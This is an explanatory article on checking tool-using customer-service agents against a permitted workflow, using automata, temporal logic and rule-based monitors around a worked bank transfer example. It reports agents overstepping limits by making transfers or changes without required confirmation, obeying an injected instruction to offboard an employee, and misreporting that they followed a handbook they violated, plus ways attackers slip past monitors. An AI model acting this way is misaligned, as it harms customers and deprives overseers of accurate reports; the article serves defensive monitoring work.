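# Checking multi-turn agent conversations against a permitted workflow

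## What the detector looks for and why single messages do not show it

A tool-using agent is a large language model that can operate software. It answers a customer in ordinary language and can call tools that look up records, change a booking or move money. Companies have begun to use such agents in customer service, where each one works under a written policy that sets out what the agent may do and what has to happen first. Workflow checking uses the conversation itself to establish whether the agent kept to that policy. The detector follows the conversation through a fixed set of permitted steps and flags any step the agent takes that the policy does not permit at that point.

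A session is one whole conversation between a user and an agent, together with the agent's tool calls and their results. Some tool calls only retrieve information. Others, the write calls, change records or move money, and most policies focus on these. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a simulated bank whose policy is fairly typical. The agent must first find the customer's record by email address, may send money only to verified beneficiaries, and must list the details of the action and get a clear "yes" before any write call. Policies can be much longer. The bank in *τ-Knowledge* (2026) has a knowledge base of 698 documents, including step-by-step protocols that branch on the state of the customer's account. According to *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026), almost every deployed agent framework puts a rule such as "get a yes first" in the system prompt, the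 standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation begins, and relies on the model to follow it.

Most steps in a session are irrelevant to the policy. The relevant ones, such as "identity verified" or "transfer confirmed", are called events, and the trace lists them in the order they happened. The detector compares the trace with a finite automaton, which is a short list of possible situations, called states, with rules for which events may happen in each state and which state each event leads to. The session is always in one of these states, and an event is a violation if the current state has no rule for it.

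### A transfer without a yes

Suppose a bank requires its agent to verify the customer's identity, state the recipient and the amount, and obtain an explicit yes before making an external transfer. A customer (1) asks about transfer limits, (2) passes an identity check, (3) has the account ending 4471 saved as a payee "for later", and (4) asks what the fee would be on 900 pounds to that account. After the agent tells her the fee, she (5) replies "Fine, carry on with that then", and the agent transfers the 900 pounds.

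The identity check took place, but the other two steps are missing. The agent never stated the recipient and amount of a transfer it was about to make. It quoted a fee, and even if the quote repeated the sum and the account number, it was answering a question about price. The customer also never gave an explicit yes to the transfer, because the agent had not proposed one. Her last message may refer to a transfer, or to the arrangement as it stood, with the payee saved for later and the fee now known. Quite possibly she did want the money sent, but the policy requires an explicit yes so that the bank does not have to guess.

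A content filter such as Llama Guard, a model that sorts text into a fixed set of harm categories, would flag none of the messages in this conversation. They are a question about limits, an identity check, a request to save a payee, a question about a fee and a phrase of assent. Bank customers send messages like these all day. A check on the transfer call would also find no problem, because the money leaves the customer's own account, the payee is on her list, and we assume the amount is within her limit.

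In a second version of this session, the agent writes after message (5) that it will send 900 pounds to the account ending 4471 and asks whether to go ahead. The customer answers "yes", and the agent makes the transfer. The tool call is identical to the one in the original session, so a check that sees only the call must give both sessions the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) make this argument formally in *POLICYGUARD* and also tested what the dialogue contributes. Their verifier, a second language model that reviews each write call before it executes, normally reads the full conversation. When they hid the messages between user and agent from it, the agent completed none of the 104 runs in which the right outcome was a permitted change, because the verifier could not tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones and blocked both. With the messages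 restored, the agent completed 26 percent of them.

*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) also uses twins. It pairs each of 100 office workflows that end in a policy violation with a compliant workflow that ends in the same action. A language model caught 9 percent of the violations when it judged only the final action, and 96 percent when it first reconstructed the state of the workflow, such as which approvals existed and what information had gone into a draft. The 9 percent needs caution because the benchmark includes only cases in which no single action reveals the violation. The comparison of existing safeguards is more informative. Llama Guard 3, a content filter, predictably let through all of the state-dependent violations. But a rule-based check with access to all the earlier steps still let through 92 percent, and GuardAgent, a stronger method that reasons about the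 sequence of steps, let through 39 percent. Access to the history is evidently not enough. A detector also has to work out from the history where the session stands, and the detector described here uses the automaton's current state to represent this.

This difficulty also arises outside conversation and does not depend on language. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a purchasing agent that may spend up to 100 dollars on one item and 250 dollars in a day. Three purchases of 90 dollars each stay within the item limit, but their total of 270 dollars exceeds the daily limit. A more accurate check on single purchases would not catch this, because the violation depends on the total.

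Checking the final result does not fix the single-step approach either. In the bank example, the records show a payment of 900 pounds to a saved payee, just as they would after a properly confirmed transfer. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a regulatory example in which two agents file identical disputes over an unauthorised transaction, but only one gives the customer a notice that United States banking rules require in that case. Test suites that score agents by the final state of a database also miss skipped steps. In one series of Sikaroudi's airline tests, the standard agent changed a booking without the required yes in 13 tasks, and 8 of the 13 still earned full marks. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports another airline run in which the agent earned a perfect score without ever checking that its changes took effect.

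### Harmful messages, forbidden actions, skipped steps

Different agent safeguards check for harmful messages, forbidden actions and skipped steps. Whether a message is harmful depends on its content. Whether an action is forbidden depends on the call, its arguments and the records behind it. For example, a transfer out of another client's account is forbidden however often the customer confirms it. Whether the agent skipped a required step depends on what happened earlier in the session, and the action that follows may be routine for the bank.

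*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) separates forbidden actions, such as granting a change the customer is ineligible for, from omitted requirements, such as identification or confirmation. *trajectory-judge* (2026) also treats a skipped precondition as a separate type of failure, such as a refund issued before anyone confirmed eligibility. Ordering rules are similar. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), gives the example of authentication before access to data, and in *MENTOR* (2026) an agent may book a flight at step 5 of a procedure but not at step 2.

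General good sense is not enough to work out such rules. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a software company's procedure after a service outage: verify what the customer is entitled to, open a ticket, offer a 30-day extension, and if the customer declines, offer a 50 percent credit. An agent that immediately refunds an annoyed customer has done something kind and ordinary, but it has broken the procedure, and no one could tell without the company's own document.

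Rules of this sort make up a large part of realistic policies. Kang and his co-authors counted the requirements in the policies of three simulated businesses and found that 67 percent were procedural for an airline, and nearly all were for a retailer and a telecoms company. Requirements that fix a strict sequence made up 54 percent at the telecoms company, where troubleshooting proceeds from diagnosis to instruction to verification, and under 5 percent at the other two. A detector can often wait until the agent proposes the write call to check a plain prerequisite, such as "identity verified at some point before the transfer". But a strict sequence also constrains the agent's earlier steps, including those that involve no write call.

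Finding that no steps were skipped does not answer the other questions. A fraudster with stolen credentials who passes the identity check, reads the recipient and the amount, and types "yes" produces a trace with no skipped steps.

### Who causes a skipped step

Nobody in the bank example need have meant any harm. The *PolicyGuard* paper treats this as the normal case for company policy: the user and the agent are both honest, and the failure is one of procedure. A customer in a hurry is enough to cause such a failure. When asked for confirmation, Sikaroudi's simulated customers tell the agent to "just do it and stop asking". This expresses impatience without confirming the action, but an agent disposed to be helpful may take it as permission.

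A manipulator can produce the same trace on purpose by leading the agent to the write call through requests that each look routine. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes the corresponding technique in jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce text it should refuse. The attacker spreads the malicious intent over many turns so that no single message contains it. Some detectors address this by scoring the risk of the whole conversation, which is different from checking it against a procedure.

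The push can also come from text that the agent reads while it works. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) tests how well agents follow long workplace manuals. In one case, an authoritative-sounding instruction in the working environment called for offboarding an employee, but the manual required the agent to hold the request and escalate it. In every trial the researchers examined, GPT-5.5 went ahead with the offboarding. It filed the ticket, revoked the employee's access, requested final pay, announced the departure to colleagues and updated the roster. A bank agent that opens a customer's uploaded invoice faces the same hazard if the invoice contains a line stating that the customer has already approved the payment.

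Agents often depart from the workflow without being pushed to. In *MANTRA* (2026), which tested agents against procedural manuals, 58 percent of failed checks concerned a required tool call that the agent never made, and 2 percent concerned calls in the wrong order. The agents tended to make the write call without first doing the lookup that the manual requires. An agent's own report does not reliably reveal the omission. In *HANDBOOK.md*, nearly every failed run ended with the agent confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had violated. This is a good reason to run the check outside the agent.

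The cause makes no difference to the check. The hurried customer, the manipulator, the doctored invoice and the careless agent all leave a trace in which a transfer directly follows an identity check. The bank will still want to know the cause when it decides what to do next.

### From messages to a verdict

The detector passes messages and tool results to a labeller, which decides which events have occurred. From the same material, the detector infers the user's sub-goals, the intermediate steps she is trying to complete, and tracks her open requests, which are those the agent has not yet completed or refused and she has not dropped. The sub-goals determine which part of the policy applies, and the events move the policy automaton from state to state. After each event, the conformance check compares the trace with the automaton and returns a verdict of violated, satisfied, or not yet decided.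 The response can range from a note for a human reviewer to a block on the call.

In the bank session, the labeller would record "identity verified" at step (2), based on a tool result. The *PolicyGuide* system of Kang and colleagues sensibly counts facts and eligibility only when a tool result confirms them, but accepts the user's choices and consent from her own messages. The questions about limits and fees and the request to save a payee open and close without moving the automaton towards a transfer. Message (5) perhaps opens a request to send money. When the agent issues the transfer call, the automaton is still in the state "identity verified", which has no rule for a transfer, so the verdict is "violated". If the check runs before the call takes effect, the bank still has the 900 pounds and the agent can ask the question it left out.

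Researchers developed the parts of this pipeline separately. The inference of sub-goals comes from plan recognition, a branch of artificial intelligence that predates language models and infers a person's goal from the actions seen so far. Dialogue state tracking keeps a record of what the user of a conversational system wants and updates it after every turn; the list of open requests is a record of this kind. Process mining reconstructs how an organisation's procedures actually ran from logs of events, each belonging to a case such as one insurance claim. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) applies process mining to chat by treating each session as a case. This also needs a labelling stage, because an agent can word the same request for confirmation in many ways.

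The automaton comes from computer security. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) introduced security automata for monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Its simplest example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. Each action is allowed on its own. The automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and it rejects a send only in the second.

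## Turning a written policy into an automaton

Schneider's file-reading rule needs only two states. The bank's transfer rule needs a few more, and someone has to derive them from a document written for human staff. Sikaroudi gives a formal definition that suits agents, in which a policy automaton has five parts. It has a finite set of states S and a finite set of actions A. Every session begins in the initial state s₀, and the procedure is over once it reaches one of the final states, F. The transition relation δ maps a state s and an action a to δ(s, a), the set of states the action may lead to. If δ(s, a) is undefined, the automaton does not permit that action in that state.

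The relation gives a set of possible next states because the outcome of an action is not always known in advance. An identity check may pass or fail, and the tool's return value determines the next state. In the detector, the actions are the events the labeller records, including things the customer does, such as confirming.

### The bank's automaton

The bank's transfer rule can be written as an automaton with five states. Each cell below gives the next state, and a dash marks an event the automaton does not permit.

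| State | General question | Identity check | Agent states recipient and amount | Customer confirms | Customer changes recipient or amount | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | General | Verified, or General if it fails | – | General | General | – |
| Verified | Verified | Verified | Proposed | Verified | Verified | – |
| Proposed | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed | Confirmed | Proposed | – |
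| Confirmed | Confirmed | Confirmed | Proposed | Confirmed | Proposed | Done |
| Done | – | – | – | – | – | – |

In the earlier example, the automaton reaches Verified and stays there, so the table entry for the transfer is a dash, meaning the transfer isn't permitted. In the second version of the customer's session, the automaton passes through Proposed and Confirmed to Done.

Until the transfer is complete, nothing the customer says is a violation. Kang and colleagues make the same assumption in their formal model, where a user's reply can change the situation but only the agent can break the procedure. If the customer says "make it 950" after confirming 900, the automaton returns to Proposed, and a transfer would again be a violation. A bare "yes" should not move it forward then, because the customer has to agree to a specific action whose details the agent has stated, and the agent has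 not yet stated the new amount.

One dash in the table depends on how the policy is read. The bank's policy lists the identity check before the statement of recipient and amount, but the bank may accept either order as long as both happen before the money moves. The table assumes the listed order is required. Written policies often contain lists like this, and whoever builds the automaton has to ask the policy's owner which ones must be followed in order.

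### Checks on the automaton's shape

Concordat, Sikaroudi's Python library, tests five conditions when a developer defines an automaton. If the automaton fails a test, Concordat rejects it and gives a message naming the faulty states.

1. There is at least one final state. Without one, no procedure could ever finish.
2. Final states allow no actions. This prevents a second transfer after Done.
3. Every defined transition leads to at least one state. Otherwise an action could count as permitted while having nowhere to go.
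4. Every state is reachable from the initial state. An unreachable state usually means that the author forgot a transition. If the bank's table lost the step from Verified to Proposed, no session could reach Proposed, Confirmed or Done.
5. Every state can reach a final state. This rules out dead ends. Suppose the bank adds a state called Locked for customers who fail the identity check three times, and gives it no exits. The agent could then neither help such a customer nor hand her to a colleague.

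These conditions concern only the structure of the automaton. A version that permits a transfer directly from General would satisfy all five, so someone still has to compare the automaton with the written policy.

### Tying a yes to one payment

The state Confirmed records that the customer agreed to something, but not what. Suppose she confirms a transfer of 900 pounds to the account ending 4471, and the agent sends 9,000 pounds, or sends the 900 to another saved payee. The event is a transfer and the state is Confirmed, so the table permits either transfer.

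Sikaroudi's own airline tests use an even looser automaton with two states, "chatting" and "confirmed". A customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" moves the session to "confirmed", and any other customer message moves it back to "chatting". In "confirmed", the agent may use every write tool, so one yes permits any number of changes of any kind until the customer next writes. Sikaroudi concedes that the keyword test would also accept "yes, but not that one".

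Giving the automaton variables solves this much more simply than adding a separate Confirmed state for every recipient and amount. A customer with 50 payees and a limit of 10,000 pounds would need 50 million such states, counting in pence. With variables, the automaton stores the recipient and amount when the customer confirms. The transition from Confirmed to Done then gets a guard, which is a condition on the call's arguments. Here, the arguments must equal the stored values. *PolicyGuide*, Kang and colleagues' system, keeps a similar record for each request, listing the values the agent should pass to the tool and the tool result or user message that established each one.

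A confirmation should also work only once. In the table, the automaton therefore moves to Done after the transfer. If the customer then wants something else, the detector can start a new copy in Verified, because the identity check still holds. A single automaton for the whole session would have to return to Verified after each transfer, because a loop from Confirmed to itself would let one yes authorise every later transfer.

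Customers also make several requests at once. One may ask to pay her landlord 900 pounds and her sister 60, and then confirm only the payment to her sister. An automaton with one current state cannot represent this, and merging the two requests into one larger automaton takes 25 states, or 125 for three requests. *PolicyGuide* instead gives each open request its own position in the workflow. New requests start at the entry point and continuing ones keep their place, while the system drops abandoned requests and merges duplicates. This makes the labeller's task harder, because it must decide which request a "yes" belongs to.

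### The rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic offers a way to state the rule without listing any states. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators to ordinary logic that refer to other moments in a trace. The core of the bank's rule is:

always (transfer → previously ((no change and no transfer) since confirm))

Every transfer must follow a customer confirmation, with no change of recipient or amount and no other transfer in between.

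Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2026) define the operators in *Automata-less Monitoring via Trace-Checking*. "A since B" is true at a given moment if B was true at that moment or an earlier one, and A has been true at every moment after B was true, up to and including the given moment. "Previously", written Y, is true if the condition it applies to was true exactly one step earlier, and it is always false at the start of the trace. The rule needs Y because otherwise the transfer being checked would itself count as a transfer since the confirmation, and the rule would forbid every payment.

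In the trace confirm, transfer, transfer, the first transfer meets the condition because it comes immediately after the confirmation. The second fails because another transfer lies between it and the confirmation. The transfer in confirm, change, transfer also fails, because the change comes after the confirmation. A second rule, always (transfer → once verified), covers the identity check, where "once" means at some point up to now. Adding variables ties the confirmation to one payment, so that a transfer to recipient r of amount a requires a confirmation of r and a.

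Both rules are safety properties, meaning they require that something bad never happens. Every trace that violates a safety property contains a bad prefix, a finite beginning that violates the property however the trace continues. An unconfirmed transfer completes a bad prefix, and later confirmation does not undo the violation. The detector can therefore report the violation as soon as the transfer happens.

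Duties to do something later are more awkward because the agent still has time to comply until the session closes. For example, the telecoms policy that Kang and colleagues studied requires the agent, after lifting a suspension, to tell the customer to reboot her phone. Attaching the duty to a later event often solves this. The same policy requires the agent to verify that a bill shows as paid before telling the customer so, and a rule can check for that verification when the agent tells her. For the reboot instruction, the later event could be the close of the session. Brunello and colleagues cite a 1992 result that every safety property expressible in LTL can be written in this backward-looking form, as "always" followed by a formula about the past.

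Such a formula compiles into an automaton because the monitor can update the formula's truth value after each event. The "since" part of the bank's rule is true now if the customer has just confirmed, or if it was true one step ago and the current event is neither a change nor a transfer. The monitor only needs to store one bit. A confirmation switches the bit on, a change or a transfer switches it off, and a transfer while it is off is a violation. The automaton's three states are "on", "off" and "violated". The five-state table adds the identity check and the proposal.

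Longer formulas need more bits, and each combination of bits may be a state. For formulas about the past, the number of states grows at most exponentially with the length of the formula. With operators about the future, the growth can be doubly exponential. Brunello and colleagues show that for "always" rules about the past on finite traces, the monitor can evaluate the formula directly on the trace so far, without building the automaton. This takes time proportional to the length of the trace times the length of the formula. The method works because every bad prefix of such a rule contains enough information to show the violation. A bank with dozens of rules could evaluate each one separately and tell a reviewer which one the agent broke.

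### How much of a policy has an order

Not every requirement needs an automaton. Kang and colleagues' percentages for the airline, the retailer and the telecoms company come from a hand count that sorts each requirement by the information a checker would need. The telecoms company has two documents, one for accounts and one for technical support.

| Policy | Call arguments are enough | Plain prerequisite | Strict sequence | Total |
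|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 14 | 27 | 2 | 43 |
| Retailer | 0 | 27 | 1 | 28 |
| Telecoms, accounts | 1 | 21 | 7 | 29 |
| Telecoms, technical support | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

A plain prerequisite depends on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. Kang and colleagues put "state the details, get a yes, then act" in this group, so most of the bank's transfer rule would belong there too. For the airline and the retailer, a checklist consulted at each write call would cover nearly everything. The two differ in the first column because their tools are designed differently. The airline's booking call contains the whole reservation, so a checker can count the passengers in it. The retailer's calls mostly refer to an order by its number, so the checker has to look up the rest.

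An automaton is most useful for the telecoms policies. To collect an overdue bill, the agent must check that the bill is overdue, send a payment request, tell the customer to look for it, take the payment only after she accepts, and then verify that the bill shows as paid. It may lift a line's suspension only after the customer has paid all overdue bills, and not at all if her contract has ended. In technical support, the order is phone signal, then mobile data, then picture messages. The customer carries out many of the fixes on her own phone, so the agent may make no write calls in a whole session.

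The researchers classified the three benchmark policies themselves, and another reader might classify some parts differently. But the gap between 2 strict sequences in the airline policy and 27 in the telecoms policy is too wide for this to matter much.

### Writing the automaton by hand

The most direct method is for a developer to read the policy and write the automaton. In Concordat, the developer labels each tool with the state in which the agent may use it and the state that follows. In Sikaroudi's example of a refund agent, an identity check leads to "verified" or "denied", a proposed refund leads to "awaiting approval", and a human decision ends the procedure in "refunded" or "denied". The library builds the automaton from these labels, runs the five checks and draws a diagram that lets a compliance officer review the process without reading code.

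Concordat also catches a mistake that is likely in large organisations, where one team writes a careful procedure and another adapts it. Suppose the second team adds an "instant refund" tool that leads straight to "refunded". The library follows the original and adapted automata in parallel, tracking which states the original could be in after the actions they share. It finds that the adapted version reaches "refunded" by a route the original does not allow, so it rejects the adapted version and prints both routes. Any step that needs a human decision in the original must also need one in the adapted version.

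This checks later versions against the first one, but any error in the first version carries over to the rest. Only a person who compares the diagram with the policy, or a test session with a known answer, will reveal a condition that the developer overlooked. Large workflows make this harder. The workflow graphs that Kang and colleagues generated for their three businesses have 104 to 158 nodes, which is a lot to write and keep up to date by hand.

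### Compiling it from the policy text

*PolicyGuide* leaves the writing to a language model, GPT 5.4, which works through six stages before any customer appears:

1. It extracts the tools and marks those that make write calls, leaving out actions on the customer's own device.
2. It derives the types of request, the procedures they share and the ordered steps of each, and audits whether the plan covers the policy.
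3. It reviews the plan.
4. It generates a subgraph for each procedure. Software checks the format, the model gets one attempt at repair, and a further review examines the branches.
5. It connects the subgraphs to a common opening in which the agent identifies the customer and classifies the request.
6. Software checks the whole graph for unreachable nodes, references to tools that do not exist, faulty branches and write tools that no node authorises. The model reviews how the graph corresponds to the policy, and the pipeline removes unused parts.

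The researchers then freeze the graph. It is looser than the bank's table because each node has a condition in ordinary language, and a language model decides during the session whether the conversation meets it. The order of the steps is fixed, but the model can still misjudge whether to move from one to the next.

Software checks on the final graphs raised only one flag, which was that no path in the telecoms graph authorised the tool for switching roaming off. The graph was right, since the policy tells agents when to switch roaming on but never permits them to switch it off. Such checks can detect a write tool that no path leads to, but they can't detect a path that leads to the tool without asking for confirmation, because that path is still well formed.

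Kang and colleagues therefore compared each graph with its policy by hand, checking the types of request, the order of prerequisites and the authorisation of write calls. Encouragingly, they used the graphs without editing them. But they generated only one graph per business, with one model, so we do not know how much the graphs would change with a second run or a different model. They also warn that a generated workflow can copy mistakes from the policy or add restrictions the policy does not contain. Customer complaints will probably reveal an added restriction, but a missing one may go unnoticed for a long time.

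### Writing rules over an event graph

A bank can also do without a drawn automaton and write logical rules that the monitor applies to the history of the session. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, do this with a tool first released in February 2026 as PCAS and now called FORGE. The rules are in Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases. In their notation, the bank's requirement could begin like this:

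`Deny(a) :- Transfer(a), not ConfirmedAsStated(a).`

The monitor denies a transfer unless it can derive that the customer confirmed the transfer as stated. Further rules define what counts as confirmed. Datalog treats anything it cannot derive as false, so under this rule, missing a customer's yes blocks a payment rather than allowing an unauthorised one. A denial overrides any rule that allows the same action.

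The history is a graph rather than a list, which matters when several agents work at once and events have no single order. Its nodes are messages, tool calls and results, and an edge means that one event may have influenced another. In a system that searches for drug side effects, Palumbo and colleagues required each agent to obtain approval before it read official drug labels, and an approval given in one agent session did not carry over to another. Without the monitor, the agents made 40 unauthorised accesses in 15 runs. With it they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct. Since the monitor blocks whatever the rules deny, the informative results are the 40 accesses without it and the unchanged accuracy with it.

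Another of their rules closely resembles the bank's. A coding assistant may publish its changes only after security scans have covered every recent edit. A new edit therefore requires another scan before publishing, just as a new amount requires another confirmation.

A language model can translate a written policy into such rules, and Palumbo and colleagues propose checking the result for coverage, meaning that every relevant requirement in the text has at least one rule, and faithfulness, meaning that the text justifies every rule. Other checks look for rules that contradict or duplicate one another. Nothing guarantees that the translation is correct. Once the rules are in place, denied actions are guaranteed not to execute, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor and the facts given to the monitor are true. Some of those facts come from conversation. For example,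 one airline rule blocks a booking with checked bags if the customer did not ask for any, so a person or program has to decide whether she asked.

The language has no built-in way to express time or uncertainty. A rule such as "within 24 hours" needs extra bookkeeping, and a classifier that is 60 percent sure of a yes has to report either a yes or a no. Strict rules can also reduce the agent's success on ordinary tasks. In a test with malicious instructions hidden in tool results, adding the monitor to a simple prompting defence cut successful attacks from 14.1 to 0.9 percent, but ordinary task success fell from 83.7 to 62.5 percent. In customer service tests, average task success across three models rose instead, from 74.7 to 81.5 percent for an airline and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent for a retailer. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports that the original PCAS raised compliance with policy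 from 48 to 93 percent.

### Learning it from logs

If no usable policy document exists, the automaton can be built from past behaviour. Dang (2026), in *Enforcing Benign Trajectories*, builds one from logs of tool calls made during verified normal operation. Each state is the current tool and up to three tools used just before it. The automaton permits any step between states that appears in the logs. Each transition also has guards on the arguments. Numbers must fall within the observed range plus a small margin, and free text must be close in meaning to text in the logs. Sensitive arguments, such as file paths, must match values in the logs. The method discards states with fewer than three recorded onward steps as unreliable.

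Dang tested the resulting firewall, Praetor, on attacks against tool-using agents. Attacks succeeded 5.6 percent of the time on average across five scenarios. In the three scenarios with a structured workflow, they succeeded 2.2 percent of the time, compared with 12.8 percent for Aegis, a scanner that examines each call separately. Attacks that depended on a sequence of harmless-looking calls never succeeded in these three scenarios. The firewall caused 2.0 percent of legitimate tasks to fail and added 2.2 milliseconds per call.

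Dang also attached malicious endings to 1,000 normal beginnings. Only 14 of the resulting sequences followed a path the automaton permits, and the guards on arguments stopped all 14. With so few cases, the true rate at which such attacks get past these guards could be as high as 23 percent. The guards on free text are the weak point, since attackers who replaced words with synonyms got past them 18 percent of the time.

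A more basic problem for the bank is that the logs contain tool calls but no dialogue. They never show the customer saying yes, so Praetor could not tell the bank's two sessions apart. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which learns from legitimate runs too, also records whether each argument came from the user's prompt or from a tool result. This helps detect an account number planted in an invoice, but it does not show whether the customer agreed to the payment.

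The short memory can also omit an earlier identity check. Suppose many customers make four fee lookups without identifying themselves and then leave, while others pass the check, make four fee lookups and send money. After the fourth lookup, both groups are in the same state because the window no longer includes the check. The automaton would then permit a transfer in a session with no check. A longer window postpones this problem but needs more data, since each history becomes rarer.

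Above all, logs record what agents did, which may differ from what the policy permits. If agents at the bank routinely skipped a step, the learned automaton would accept the omission. Dang assumes the logs are clean, and the system's guarantees don't cover deliberate contamination. When the firewall blocks a legitimate call, a human reviewer can approve it, and the next scheduled update adds it to the automaton. But a violation that the automaton permits raises no alarm, so nobody reviews it.

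For a bank with a written policy, logs are therefore more useful for testing an automaton than for building one. The bank can replay old sessions through an automaton derived from the policy and have someone read the ones it rejects. Some will contain real violations, and others will show that the automaton lacks a step the policy allows.

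## Inferring the user's sub-goals from the dialogue

The bank's five-state automaton covers only external transfers. Saving a payee follows a different procedure, and a question about fees may not follow one at all. The detector therefore has to estimate what the customer is trying to do in order to track the session through the right automaton.

Estimating the customer's sub-goal is useful before the agent issues a transfer call. The detector can use the estimate to remind the agent to state the recipient and amount first, and to work out which request a "yes" answers when the customer has made two. The estimate adds little to the final check on the transfer, because the call itself shows which rule applies, and that rule is the same whether or not the customer wanted the money sent. Some procedures, such as much of the telecoms company's technical support, contain no write call. In these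 procedures, the detector can catch a skipped diagnostic step only if it has inferred what the customer wants fixed.

### From an utterance to a goal

Since the mid-1970s, many researchers in natural language processing have treated conversation as a form of planning. On this view, each utterance is an action in the speaker's plan, and the hearer has to discover the plan and the utterance's part in it. In 1980, Perrault and Allen applied this idea to requests phrased as something else in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*. "Do you know what the answer is?" has the form of a yes-or-no question, but the speaker usually wants the answer. However, a parent leaving a child at a station who asks "Do you know when the train leaves?" may mean the question literally and only want to hear "yes".

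Their method runs automated planning in reverse. A planning program has a set of actions, each with preconditions and effects, and arranges them into a sequence that reaches a goal. The hearer starts from an action and reasons towards the goal. One rule is that if the hearer believes the speaker wants to perform an action, the speaker plausibly wants its effects. At the bank, the customer asks about the fee, and the effect is that she learns it. She would want to know the fee before deciding on a transfer, so she may be considering one.

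None of these rules guarantees its conclusion, and several may apply to the same utterance, so Perrault and Allen use heuristics to rate how plausible each result is. They had noted a year earlier, in *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts*, that someone who asks whether something is true may want it to be true or may want it to be false. For example, a customer who asks whether a transfer today would cost extra may want to send the money today, or may be looking for a reason to wait.

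The researchers tested their account with a program that simulated an information clerk at a railway station. It took simple English sentences and handled all the examples in the 1980 paper. They chose the station because conversations there are short and travellers want only a few things. A bank's customers want more things, but its written procedures list what they can ask for.

Perrault and Allen's examples also show how a helpful agent can go too far. In one, a customer in a shop asks "Where are the steaks?" and the clerk replies "How many do you want?" The clerk has inferred that the customer wants steaks and decided to fetch them, although she may have meant to get them herself. A wrong guess does no harm here because the clerk responds with a question, whereas the bank's agent acted on a similar guess and moved 900 pounds.

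Another example is "Can you tell me the secret?" The hearer may take this literally, guess that the speaker would like to know the secret, and tell her out of kindness. Or he may recognise that she meant him to draw that conclusion and act on it. He tells her in both cases, but she requested the secret only in the second. A bank agent that infers that a customer wants to send money is in the first case until the customer makes a request.

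### Explaining several steps together

A single utterance rarely shows what someone wants, so a recogniser looks for a goal that explains everything observed so far. Kautz's *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition* starts from a library of event types, arranged in a hierarchy that shows which actions can be part of larger ones. The recogniser then looks for the smallest set of top-level actions that explains all the observed ones, according to Barzilay's summary, in *Dialogue Systems* (2004), of an earlier paper by Kautz and James Allen. Tutorial slides from the CLAIR Lab (2026) reproduce Kautz and Allen's cooking example. If someone makes fettucini and marinara sauce, a single dish explains both, so the recogniser need not assume two meals.

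The bank's customer has saved a payee and asked what it would cost to send 900 pounds to that account. Either paying the account now or preparing to pay it later would explain both steps. Since each explanation needs only one top-level action, the method infers that she is arranging a payment, but not when she wants to make it. This inference is reasonable, but the detector also needs an estimate of which explanation is more likely.

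Ramírez and Geffner, in work published in 2009 and 2010, replaced the library with a planning program and scored each goal by cost. For a given goal, the planner finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed steps and the cheapest plan that avoids them. If the observed steps are a detour, the person probably has some other goal. Writing Δ for the first cost minus the second, the likelihood of the steps given the goal is:

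P(steps | goal) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

A higher β means we expect people to act more efficiently. Suppose saving a payee takes two steps, each counted as 1. A customer who only wants information needs neither step, so Δ is 2. The likelihood that she saves a payee anyway is 0.12 when β is 1 and 0.02 when β is 2. A customer who wants to pay a new account has to save the payee, so the likelihood is 1.

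However, the likelihood is also 1 for a customer who wants to pay the same account next month. Both goals need the saved payee, so this step cannot distinguish between them. Effort is also a weaker guide to someone's goal in conversation than when they are walking across a building, because an extra question takes almost no effort and people ask about fees they will never pay.

Process mining offers a way to learn goals from logs, mainly through alignments. An alignment matches a recorded trace to a process model by finding the minimal changes that make the two agree. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) describes alignments as the state of the art for comparing observed behaviour with a reference model. According to *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024), Polyvyanyy and colleagues used process mining in 2020 to build models for recognising goals from event logs, and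 Ko and colleagues applied probabilistic trace alignment to goal recognition in 2023.

A bank could build one model from past sessions in which customers only wanted information, another from sessions in which they set up a payee, and a third from sessions in which they made a payment. It would then align the current session with each model, and the one that required the least change would indicate the most likely goal. Agents' bad habits in the logs do less harm here than when the bank learns its policy automaton from them. If agents often skipped the confirmation, the bank could still use a model built from those sessions to identify a customer who wants to pay. But someone first has to determine what each past customer wanted.

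### The bank example in numbers

The detector uses Bayes' rule to combine what the bank knows about its customers in general with what this customer has said. It starts with a probability for each possible goal. After each message, it multiplies each probability by the likelihood of that message given the goal, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. The starting probabilities and likelihoods below are invented.

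| | Information only | Payee for later | Send now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood of saving the payee | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Probability afterwards | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Likelihood of the fee question | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Probability afterwards | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Likelihood of "carry on with that then" | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Probability afterwards | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

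When the customer saves the payee, the three products are 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.014, 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.120 and 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.050. They add up to 0.184, so the value for "send now" is 0.050 / 0.184 = 0.27. The fee question raises this to 0.60, and "carry on" raises it to 0.90.

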